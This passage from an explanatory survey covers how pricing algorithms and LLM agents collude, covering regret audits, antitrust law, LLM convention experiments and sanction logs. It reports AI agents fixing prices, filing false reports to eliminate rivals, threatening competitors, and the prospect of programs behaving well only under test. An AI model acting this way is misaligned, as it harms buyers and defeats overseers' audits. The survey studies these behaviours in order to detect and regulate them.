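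Prices can move together without failing the audit. Hotels in a business district charge more during the week because demand is higher then, and each hotel would do so whatever the others did. To allow for such information and still detect collusion, the auditor has to replace prices one by one instead of comparing the whole record with a single fixed price. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and all others 0.66, the price that its rival always charges.

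In the example, the seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would have earned with the best single price, so that comparison does not reveal collusion. If the seller had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66 and kept the price of 0.30 for the others, it would have earned about 0.191. This finer comparison reveals the collusion, which is confined to the buyers who can pay.

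The log must contain the price in each round, the quantity sold, and the probability the program gave each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If a program charges 1.60 in 2% of rounds, for example, each sale at 1.60 counts fifty times. Estimates for rare prices are therefore noisy, so the auditor needs a long log. In the original version of the test, a program also had to charge every possible price now and then. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this condition. For prices the seller never charged, the auditor considers the levels of demand that fit the data and assumes the one that makes the regret largest. The seller passes if its regret is low even under that assumption.

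The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the seller's cost, and the auditor may know only a range for it. The seller then passes if its regret is low for any cost in the range. In the market above, the monopoly price of 1.92 would be the competitive price if both sellers had a cost of about 1.53, so sellers whose true cost is 1 can charge it and pass if the auditor considers 1.53 plausible. The GPT-5.2 agents' average price of 1.79 would pass at a cost of about 1.37. Hartline and colleagues showed this problem with Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers failed when the auditor knew their cost precisely and passed when the range extended far above it.

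*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes how members of a coalition can coordinate their bids so that each member's prices, taken alone, are distributed as they would be under competition. A test based only on one seller's price level then flags the coalition no more often than it wrongly flags an honest seller. Testing for regret doesn't help, because honest sellers in a noisy market also have some regret, and an auditor who tolerates theirs will tolerate the coalition's. The paper estimates from real data that a coalition of five could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of sellers' revenue this way, depending on how the analyst measures the noise among honest sellers.

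Applied to four pairs of sellers, the two tests often disagree:

| The two sellers | After a forced price cut | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Each punishes price cuts | The rival cuts sharply, then returns to the high price | Both fail |
| Both overestimate what high prices earn and ignore each other | The rival does not react | Both fail |
| A learns, B draws prices from fixed odds | B does not react | A passes, B fails |
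| Both price as if their costs were higher | The rival reacts as a competitive seller would | Both pass |

B fails because it charges well below A's price in most rounds, when charging just under it would have earned more. Roth, one of the researchers behind that example, told Quanta Magazine that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline replied that collusion takes two, and that there must be something a single seller can do to avoid it. By his definition the pair is not colluding, but his audit would still rule out B's program.

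### What the law requires

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three involve more than one party, so a firm that charges a high price on its own initiative does not violate the section. Hartline and colleagues trace how strictly courts have applied this requirement. In rulings of 1939 and 1946, the Supreme Court found illegal collusion among firms that had made no explicit agreement. By 1993, it held that when firms keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, the practice is "not in itself unlawful". A 2015 decision on the price of text messages confirmed that this practice, known as tacit collusion, does not violate the Act on its own. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

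One reason for this restraint is that a judge would not know what to order. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that courts tolerate parallel pricing because they could hardly tell a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices, not because such pricing is desirable. The regret audit comes close to requiring firms to ignore those reactions, since it holds rivals' prices fixed. This would be an odd demand to make of a human manager, but a program can meet it because computer scientists have known for years how to write pricing programs whose regret disappears over time.

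The LLM agents in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices over a private channel, which would be plainly illegal under the current standard if managers of rival companies did it. The GPT-4 agents that came close to monopoly profits did so without exchanging a message, which would not be plainly illegal, even though a buyer would notice no difference between the two cases.

European law covers somewhat more. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The firms need not have agreed on a plan, but they must have had some contact. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, it added that parallel prices prove a concerted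 practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

Contact can take place in public or through software. The European Commission objected when container shipping companies kept announcing future price increases. As Idowu and colleagues recount, it did not fine them but had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. In *Eturas*, a Lithuanian case that the Court of Justice decided in 2016, the operator of a booking system messaged travel agencies to announce a cap on online discounts, which the system then applied. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. Two LLM agents that only watch each other's posted prices have had no contact of this kind, so Article 101 probably does not apply to them either.

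### One pricing program for many sellers

A collusion case is easier to bring when rivals use the same pricing service, because each of them has a contract with it. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential rent data and received recommendations based on their competitors' data. Attorney General Merrick Garland said, in a statement that Hartline and colleagues quote, that "using software as the sharing mechanism does not immunize this scheme". In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and would train its models on such data only if they were at least twelve months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

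Using the same program is not enough to establish a violation. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Each hotel had licensed the software independently and could reject its recommendations, and the appeal did not rest on a claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Judges have also disagreed about how much a plaintiff must prove. Some practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, so a court does not examine their effects. For others, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In the private lawsuits against RealPage, a judge in Tennessee chose the rule of reason in 2023. A year later, a judge in Seattle held that the per se rule could apply to similar claims against Yardi, another provider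 of rental software.

California and New York responded with statutes signed in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law bars anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

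New York's statute covers only rented homes but goes further there. It applies to software that collects rents, lease terms or similar data from several landlords, analyses them and recommends what to charge. A landlord who uses these recommendations to set rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, breaks the law. San Francisco had already passed an ordinance in 2024 against rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. Hartline and colleagues object that such bans also exclude software that promotes competition.

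Many sellers that use LLMs could fall under the California definition. Two shops that each run an agent on the same model, and give it the other's public prices, arguably use a common method that relies on competitor data. But they would not violate the statute without a conspiracy or coercion. So the new laws mostly cover software that links competitors, and leave out agents that separately learn to keep prices high, which are the subject of most of the experiments.

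### Whether to prohibit more

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed closing this gap by prohibiting certain pricing programs, in particular those that reward competitors for high prices and punish them for price cuts. He argues that courts insist on evidence of communication partly because they cannot observe what a manager is thinking, but they can examine a program. An authority could read the code or test the program on invented market data.

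Hartline and colleagues doubt that either method would work well. The code of a program built on a neural network reveals little about how the program will behave. Tests can cover only a few of the situations a program will meet, and a firm could design the program to behave well during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. The experiments above also show that sellers can keep prices high without any punishment. And because a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, an authority would have to define how large a reaction is too large.

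Hartline and colleagues would instead require every pricing program to pass the regret audit. They regard this as a per se rule and argue that it would not harm the market, because any good program can pass after small changes. They would add a rule-of-reason inquiry into what costs are reasonable if the auditor knows little about a seller's costs. The broader motivation, given in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), is that low regret could do for the study of algorithms what the assumption of rationality has done for the study of human decisions. Chassang and Ortner make a related proposal, which would leave the seller's program unchanged but place a second program around it that keeps regret low.

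Others consider the existing law sufficient. Garland argued that a scheme is just as illegal when software carries it out, and the RealPage settlement suggests that authorities can use the law as it stands to obtain real changes. It works well for shared pricing services and for agents that exchange messages about prices, but not for agents that only observe each other. Its defenders therefore have to argue that this problem is small or that new rules would do more harm. The size of the problem is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from simulated markets with two to five sellers, but the higher petrol margins in Germany are a reason not to dismiss it.

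A stricter law would also apply to firms that did not intend to collude. A shop owner could easily write something like Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, which did not mention cooperating with a rival. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions could unfairly penalise companies for emergent behaviour they did not program. The regret audit would not protect these firms, because it evaluates what a program did in the market regardless of what its owner intended.

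The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction, and conclude that the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. But those guidelines concern practices that are already illegal. If outcomes alone became illegal, the objection about intent would be strongest against fines for past prices, because a firm may not have been able to foresee them. It would be much weaker against a duty to keep a log, submit it to an audit and repair a program that fails. New York's requirement of knowledge or reckless disregard would have a similar effect, because a firm told that its program failed an audit could no longer claim ignorance.

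### Sparing useful cooperation

Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. They warn that sanctioning every form of coordination will make agents too cautious, so that they stop cooperating even where it is legitimate and efficient. They add that the boundary depends on context, which current detection methods handle poorly.

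The tests above would not distinguish the two fishing boats in the first section from the two colluding sellers. A researcher who forced one boat to take 22.5 tonnes instead of 15 would see the other retaliate. An auditor would find that each boat passed up 56.25 in every round, as each seller did. Both tests were designed to detect restraint that self-interest in a single round cannot explain, and a well-managed lake depends on the same restraint. The cases differ because the sellers harm buyers, but that harm appears neither in the agents' profits nor in their reactions to each other.

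Competition law takes outsiders into account through Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary for it, and enough competition remains. In Lin and colleagues' study, agents divided two products between them. A complete division lowers the average cost of a unit from about 43.6 to 40 but raises the price from 63.3 to 70, so the sellers keep the entire saving and also charge buyers more. The division would fail the consumer condition. If the price had fallen to 60, the same division might have passed, although the agents' conduct towards each other would have looked much the same.

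This approach requires someone to decide in advance whose losses count. In a market, the buyers are the obvious choice, and an analyst can estimate their loss from prices and sales. But agents working on a common task often have no buyers. If two booking agents in an office swap rooms only with each other, they may simply be efficient, or they may be shutting out a third team. To find out, the office manager would have to check whether the third team still gets the rooms it needs.

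## How can a few agents steer the others through a shared rule?

A few agents can change a widely followed rule without convincing anyone. They can refuse to follow the old rule until the others give in, make an early move that the others adapt to, or use the penalties for breaking a rule against their rivals. Persuasion and a central place in a network also help, and a later section covers them. It is often harder to establish who intended the steering, if anyone did, than to show that it happened.

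### Holding out

The agents in an office may not care whether an unused booking lapses after five minutes or ten, as long as they all use the same limit. The naming game is a simple model of this kind of rule. Two players, picked at random from a group, each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain points, and if not, both lose some. No name is better than another, so each player does best to choose the name its next partner will choose.

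In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 LLM agents play this game with a list of ten letters. All agents in a group ran on the same model. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a group. At first the letters rarely matched, but groups on three of the four models settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups on the oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

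Some letters became the rule far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. For example, when agents on Llama-3.1-70B had only two letters to choose from, Q and M, and no memory of past games, they chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. Yet M became the rule in all 40 group runs. In their second game, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, whichever letter it was. The imbalance appeared in the third game. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of third choices were M. Agents then met M more often in successful games, which made them still more likely to choose it.

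Ashery and colleagues report such a group bias in every model, but their evidence for it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak. Its groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The researchers then tested how many holdouts it takes to overturn a rule. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter and added agents that always chose the other letter. The next table gives the smallest number of added agents that overturned the rule.

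| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The differences between the models are hard to interpret because the Llama-3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and a shorter memory probably makes an old rule easier to replace. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and had to name a letter before giving any reasons. A newer model that reasons first might keep a rule longer or drop it sooner.

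While the old rule stands, each of five holdouts in a group of 24 can match only the other four, so it loses about 24 points per game on average. An agent that follows the old rule still gains about 67. An agent that aims only for points therefore has no reason to hold out, and the motive has to come from outside the game. Here, the researchers fixed the holdouts' choices. In the office, the motive could come from a team that wants the five-minute limit because its agent is quick to claim empty rooms.

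A record of the choices would expose the holdouts quickly, because their choices do not depend on what they have seen. It would not show why they hold out, since an agent with a bug or an outdated instruction would behave the same way. A change of rule also does not prove that anyone held out. Groups on Llama-3.1-70B that started with Q switched to M without any holdouts, so someone who wanted M would only have needed to supply that model.

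### Going first

In a market, sellers do care which rule wins. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers into the market that Fish and colleagues had used with two. With four sellers, each earns about 8.2 per 100 potential customers at the competitive price of 1.33, and about 20.1 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, with reasoning off or set to the minimum. Lee tested markets with one model, markets with two sellers on each of two models, and a market with one seller on each model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The sellers could not exchange messages.

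All sellers set their prices at the same time, but they can respond to each other's opening prices in later rounds. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, while DeepSeek's opening price averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which the Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs. Most markets without GPT stayed near the price level they had reached by then.

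The table gives prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. It expresses profit as a share of the distance from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit | Profit by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | Gemini 88%, Claude 95% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | Gemini 59%, DeepSeek 87% |
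| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | Claude 27%, DeepSeek 39% |
| 1 of each, including GPT | 1.41 | 2% | Claude 16%, DeepSeek 12%, Gemini 9%, GPT −29% |

Four DeepSeek sellers earned about 11 each. When Gemini sellers replaced two of them, the remaining two earned 18.6 each, and the Gemini sellers earned 15.2. The DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. A price six cents lower brings in 27% more customers under the demand formula. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time.

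DeepSeek thus ended up with the larger share of a high-price market, like seller A in the lopsided split of the first section, but without threatening anyone. Economists call this price leadership, where the sellers that keep the price up lose customers to those that charge slightly less. Bichler and colleagues found the same pattern in their mixed markets, and they add that undercutting can bring down the high price it depends on.

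In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee claims that the order was the same in the market with one seller of each model, but Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. The gap between Claude and Gemini is also small, and they tied in 14 of 20 runs. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini is more convincing, since DeepSeek was ahead in 14 runs and behind in one.

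The evidence that Gemini raises the market price is less certain. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets, and in the paper's main test none of the seven differences remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Opening prices are also an incomplete explanation. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, yet four DeepSeek sellers ended up with far lower prices than four Claude sellers. How soon a seller stops cutting its price seems to matter at least as much as where it starts. An experiment that changed one model's opening price and nothing else could separate the two effects.

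A few agents can also prevent a rule from forming. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to cause this. They kept moving their prices a little towards their rivals', and the rivals kept adjusting theirs in response.

None of this looks deliberate. The instructions did not mention leading or following, and GPT's notes almost never mentioned cooperation or collusion. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earns less than half of what it would under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Agents steering the market for their own profit would be unlikely to stay at that price, so a habit of the model is the better explanation.

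A shop owner whose competitors use Gemini could still exploit the habit by choosing DeepSeek, expecting to undercut them safely. From outside, this would look like any other choice of software. Lee points out a problem for liability, which is that the seller that kept the price up gains relatively little, so a regulator who looks for the biggest gain will find a follower instead.

### Setting the ranking

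An online platform is in a stronger position than any seller because it writes a rule that all sellers must adapt to. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform where an AI shopping agent buys for consumers. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. Each chooses how heavily to embellish its product description and how much to bid for a prominent place. The platform decides how much the ranking depends on bids rather than quality, and which product gets a badge. Its only income is a share of the winning seller's bid.

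The platform and the sellers were Q-learning programs that learned over 20,000 rounds. The shopping agent was a fixed formula, not a live LLM, and it favored top positions, badges and embellished descriptions. Affonso based the strength of these biases on published tests of LLMs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

| Who learns | Consumers' gain (quality minus price) | Change |
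|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +10% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37% |

Sellers who learned to embellish helped consumers as long as the platform ranked by quality. Better products had higher profit margins, so their sellers could afford more embellishment, which swayed the shopping agent towards good purchases. Once the platform learned to favour bids, sellers of worse products could buy the top places, and the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. In a further test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' learning harmed consumers only when bids alone decided the order. Giving quality a weight of one third was enough to prevent the harm.

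The shopping agent in this model gives quality very little weight. By its formula, moving from fourth place to first multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 3.7. If the best and worst products had equal positions and descriptions, the best would be only about 5% more likely to be chosen. With all biases set to zero, the agent would choose almost at random, and consumers would gain about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get when the platform and sellers exploit the biases. So protecting consumers would require both removing the biases and making the agent give quality much more weight.

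Affonso calls the outcome "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the supply chain and do not communicate. Affonso says that neither side conditions its behaviour on the other's, although the simulated programs see the recent average of bids and embellishment before they choose. Still, no threat holds the arrangement together, because neither side would gain by stopping on its own. The sellers' profits fall. This is not collusion by the definition most economists use. It is closer to steering by the platform, whose ranking determines whether the shopping agent's biases help or harm consumers.

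The platform may not have intended the harm. A program that maximises revenue can learn to favour bids without any information about the biases, and selling prominent places is an ordinary business. An auditor could find out whether the ranking causes the harm by switching it to quality and measuring whether consumers do better, but this would not show what the platform's owner knew.

### Reporting rivals

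Enforcement gives agents another way to steer, because whoever triggers the penalties can decide who stays in the group. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings with written rules:

- Marketing agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
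- Chatbots meet in pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful or false answers.
- Fishing agents share a lake and can each take up to 100 fish per round. The rules require them to fish sustainably and to be honest about their catch.

Every agent could report any other. In the simplest version, a single report removed its target for the rest of the 15-round game, and nobody checked whether the report was true.

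Half of the agents were bad agents, meant to break the rules. In some runs, the researchers trained them on harmful advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the three settings. The good agents in those runs had the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code, so the content of the training explains any difference. In other runs, the researchers instructed the bad agents to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted at misusing reports or openly told the agents to do so. GPT-5 mini judged afterwards which agents had broken a rule, and a report counted as false if the reported agent had not broken one.

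In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents that had received harmful training filed mostly false reports, and the good agents disappeared from the game nearly as fast as the bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt score how well a system separates the two groups. A score of 1 means it removes agents at random, and a higher score means it mainly removes rule-breakers. The simple system scored 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 among the chatbots, hardly better than chance. It scored 3.14 in the fishery because the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports there.

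Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what an agent gains from reporting another. A marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, because the votes go to those who remain. In the fishery, the agents that overfish do the most damage to the others. The lake can regrow at most 225 fish per round, and an agent that takes 100 uses up nearly half of that, so removing it leaves far more fish for the others than removing an agent that takes 10.

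Easier detection could also be part of the reason. Fishing agents see how much each of the others caught, while marketing agents see only the most popular posts and chatbots see only their last opponent's answer. However, showing marketing agents 16 top posts instead of 4 did not noticeably change how often they filed false reports. A bigger problem for the incentive explanation is that agents told only to win at all costs filed many false reports in the same fishery, and these reports removed most of the participants within three rounds. The incentive to report accurately evidently works on only some agents.

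When an operator tells an agent to misuse reports, the intention is clear. The agents with harmful training are more troubling because nobody told them to misuse reports. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, and none of the good agents wrote this. A few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors in private messages. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a goal of their own that came from unrelated training. The result also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. But a platform would normally see only what agents do, not their reasoning, and honest agents sometimes file false reports by mistake. The platform therefore has to judge an agent by its reports over time.

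### Making false reports costly

An obvious remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small model do this, and the score rose to 1.89 in both marketing and chatbots. But agents still faced no penalty for false reports. When they instead removed any agent whose report failed the check, the system worked very well against agents explicitly told to misuse reports. Among chatbots with harmful training, however, it scored 0.72, worse than chance, because it also removed good agents that had made a mistake.

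The more robust solution gives each agent a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When several agents report the same target, the system adds up their scores and checks the target only if the sum reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target. An agent can exploit this formula by offsetting false reports with true ones, since two true reports for every false one keep its score at 2/3 indefinitely.

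The final version penalizes each false report more than the one before by replacing f with 3 × (1 + 2 + ... + f). After four true reports and two false ones, an agent scores 6/16, or 0.375, instead of 0.67. To keep its starting score of 2/3, it needs 6 true reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under the simple formula without falling below its starting score, but only 9 under the escalating one.

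The escalating score removed about half as many good agents as the system that believed every report, for the same share of bad agents removed. With harmfully trained agents, it reached 2.76 in marketing, 2.39 among the chatbots and 4.47 in the fishery. Checking reports alone reached 1.89, so part of the improvement comes from checking reports at all. The researchers tested five systems on 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and the escalating score came first or second in 11. Their mathematical analysis covers only a single agent with a constant share of false reports, so several agents working together might still defeat the system.

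One such method would use only true reports. Suppose that three agents report every real violation by their rivals and none by each other. The checker confirms all their reports, so their reliability scores rise, while they break the same rules without consequences. The score cannot register this bias because it counts only the reports that agents file, not the violations they leave out.

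## What does a log of sanctions reveal?

A sanction log is a time-ordered record of who penalised whom and after what conduct. To catch agents that spare each other, an operator has to record violations as well as reports. By comparing the log with a full record of what the agents did, the operator can see which violations went unpunished and which rule the agents enforce in practice, even if they claim to enforce a different one.

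### What to record

Take an invented marketplace where five sellers each use an agent. An agent can pay 5 euros to hide another seller's listing for one round, but the platform allows this only against misleading listings. One entry in the log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Round 12 |
| Sanctioner | Seller B |
| Target | Seller A |
| Conduct before | A cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 in round 11, and its listing was accurate |
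| Stated ground | Misleading listing |
| Evidence | B had read A's price but not its listing |
| Size | A lost one round of sales, worth about 30 euros |
| Cost to the sanctioner | 5 euros |
| Review | None |
| End | Round 13, with A back at 1.80 |

An operator that recorded only the stated reason for the sanction would count it as proper enforcement. The target's conduct and B's evidence both contradict that reason, since B could not have known whether the listing was misleading.

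A program assembles everything an LLM agent reads in each round, so the developer can store a record of what the agent had seen before a decision. Investigators of human cartels can rarely establish this for a manager. In the cost field, the operator should record the fee and estimate what B gained. B may win some of the customers that A loses, in which case the sanction pays for itself, as false reports did for the marketing agents in the last section.

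When an outside overseer imposes sanctions, its software can log them, as in a Cournot experiment covered in a later section. In an ordinary market, someone has to work out afterwards which moves were sanctions.

### Sanctions that nobody labels

A price war looks like competition, so an analyst has to ask whether the seller that started it was acting in its own short-term interest. In the two-seller market of the first section, suppose each seller produces 15 units until A switches to 22.5. In the next round, A produces 22.5 again and B produces 25. B's most profitable reply would have been 18.75 units, which would have earned B about 352 and A about 422. By producing 25, B earns 312.5 and A earns about 281. B gives up about 39 to reduce A's profit by about 141, and the analyst records these amounts as the sanction's cost and size.

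The conclusion hardly changes if B expected A to do something else. An output of 25 would be B's best reply only if B expected A to make 10, and nothing in A's conduct suggested that.

The method misses milder sanctions. If B had gone from 15 to 20 and stayed there, it might have been carrying out a threat to return to competition permanently, or it might have given up on restraint for its own reasons. The outputs would be the same either way. Changes in cost or demand can also cause mistakes, so the analyst should check whether prices fell at the same time in markets where neither seller operates.

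To detect an exclusion, an analyst has to compare acceptance rates. Suppose an office agent accepted 8 of 10 room swaps that team D proposed before D objected to the five-minute rule, and 1 of 10 afterwards. If the agent's answers to other teams did not change, the refusals are probably a sanction. The analyst would still have to check that the rooms D offered were as good as before.

### Which rule do the agents enforce?

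Suppose the five sellers in the invented marketplace trade for 40 rounds, which gives 200 seller-rounds. In 20 of these, the seller posts a misleading listing. In another 20, the seller cuts its price, and in the remaining 160 it does neither. The agents impose 18 sanctions, and the stated ground for each is "misleading listing".

| Conduct before | Seller-rounds | Sanctions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
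| Misleading listing | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Price cut | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Neither | 160 | 1 | 0.6% |

The agents punish price cuts nearly five times as often as misleading listings, which they are allowed to punish. The rule they enforce is a price floor, and the log may also show its level. If all 14 punished cuts went below 1.80 and the six unpunished ones stopped at or above it, the floor is 1.80.

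This split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 17 sanctions for misleading listings and price cuts had fallen at random on those 40 seller-rounds, a split this uneven would occur about once in 900 tries. This estimate assumes the sanctions are independent, which they would not be if, for example, one seller had made most of the cuts and another had singled it out.

The number of unpunished cases matters as much as the number of sanctions. If there had been 140 price cuts instead of 20, the same 14 sanctions would give a rate of 10%, lower than the rate for misleading listings. The sanctions would still be improper, but they would do little to maintain a price floor.

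The rates could also differ because everyone can see a price cut, whereas an agent has to read a listing closely to find out that it is misleading. If the agents noticed only 4 of the 20 misleading listings, they punished three quarters of those, about the same share as for price cuts. In that case, they may be no more willing to punish price cuts than dishonesty. But a seller that cuts its price still has a 70% chance of losing 30 euros, so it loses money on average unless the cut gains it more than 21 euros, compared with only 4.50 euros for a misleading listing. The sanctions therefore support a price floor whatever the agents' motives.

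### Patterns across sanctions

The rates don't show how sanctions change over time. If A loses one round of sales after its first price cut, two after its second and four after its third, the others are keeping count of the cuts. An ordinary competitive response should depend on A's current price, not on how many times A has cut it. But escalation alone is not a sign of collusion. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, included graduated sanctions among the principles behind successful management.

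The way a sanction ends can reveal more than the reason given for it. If the other agents stop hiding A's listing as soon as A returns to 1.80, without A changing the listing's wording, they wanted A to restore its price. A sanction that always lasts one round doesn't provide this evidence. In a price war, a return to the earlier high price suggests that the agents still follow the rule, as in the carrot-and-stick plan of the first section. If prices stay low, they may have abandoned it.

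It also matters which sellers impose the sanctions. Suppose B imposed 15 of the 18 and three other sellers imposed one each. The sum of the squared shares, the index that Lin and colleagues used for market shares, would be about 0.70, compared with 0.20 if all five sellers had punished equally often. The price floor would depend mostly on B, and an operator could probably remove it by suspending B's right to sanction. But B may punish most often because it loses the most customers to each price cut. The operator can check this by comparing each seller's sanctions with the sales it lost.

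Only one sanction followed neither a price cut nor a misleading listing. Its target, seller C, may have seen a price cut in the previous round and done nothing about it. Each agent would rather let someone else pay the fee of 5 euros, so a rule can fail because nobody enforces it. Punishing those who don't punish solves this problem, and in Boyd and Richerson's model it can sustain almost any behaviour. A single case could be a mistake, but if agents that stayed out of earlier sanctions are punished far more often than agents that joined in, the group probably treats enforcement as a duty.

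### Why an empty log proves little

A threat that deters all cheating is never carried out, so it leaves no sanctions in the log. If the two sellers in the first section both believe that cheating would end restraint for good, they make 15 each for a thousand rounds and the log stays empty. The log would also be empty if they competed and made 20 each, or if prices were high without any threat behind them, as in the third section.

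Prices help only if the analyst knows the sellers' costs, which the regret audit also requires. If each unit cost 55 instead of 40, two competing sellers would also produce 15 units each, and the price would be 70.

For the same reason, a falling number of sanctions is ambiguous. Suppose in the next 200 seller-rounds of the invented marketplace, sellers cut their prices only twice and the others punish both cuts. Sanctions for price cuts have dropped from 14 to 2, but the price floor is stronger than before, and the rate of punishment has risen from 70% to 100%. If nobody cuts prices, the rate is undefined because there are no cuts to punish.

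The most informative entries therefore tend to come when agents don't yet know the rule or break it by mistake. An operator should keep the log from the first round and look closely at what happens when a new seller arrives. Forcing a deviation, as Calvano and colleagues did, creates an informative entry on purpose.

### Price wars in which nobody cheated

A full log can also mislead. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Each seller in their model sees the market price, which depends on both output and demand, but can't see how much the others produce.

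A simplified version fits the two-seller market. Suppose demand is weak in one round out of ten, and buyers then pay 7.50 less for any given output. If both sellers make 15 in such a round, the price is 62.50 instead of 70. If one seller cheats by making 22.5 in a normal round, the price is also 62.50, so the other seller cannot tell cheating from weak demand.

If the sellers ignored such prices, each could cheat and the other would blame demand. They therefore have to punish any low price, whatever its cause. Whenever the price falls below 70, each seller produces 20 units for two rounds and then returns to 15. With a δ of 0.9, the punishment must last at least two rounds to make cheating unprofitable.

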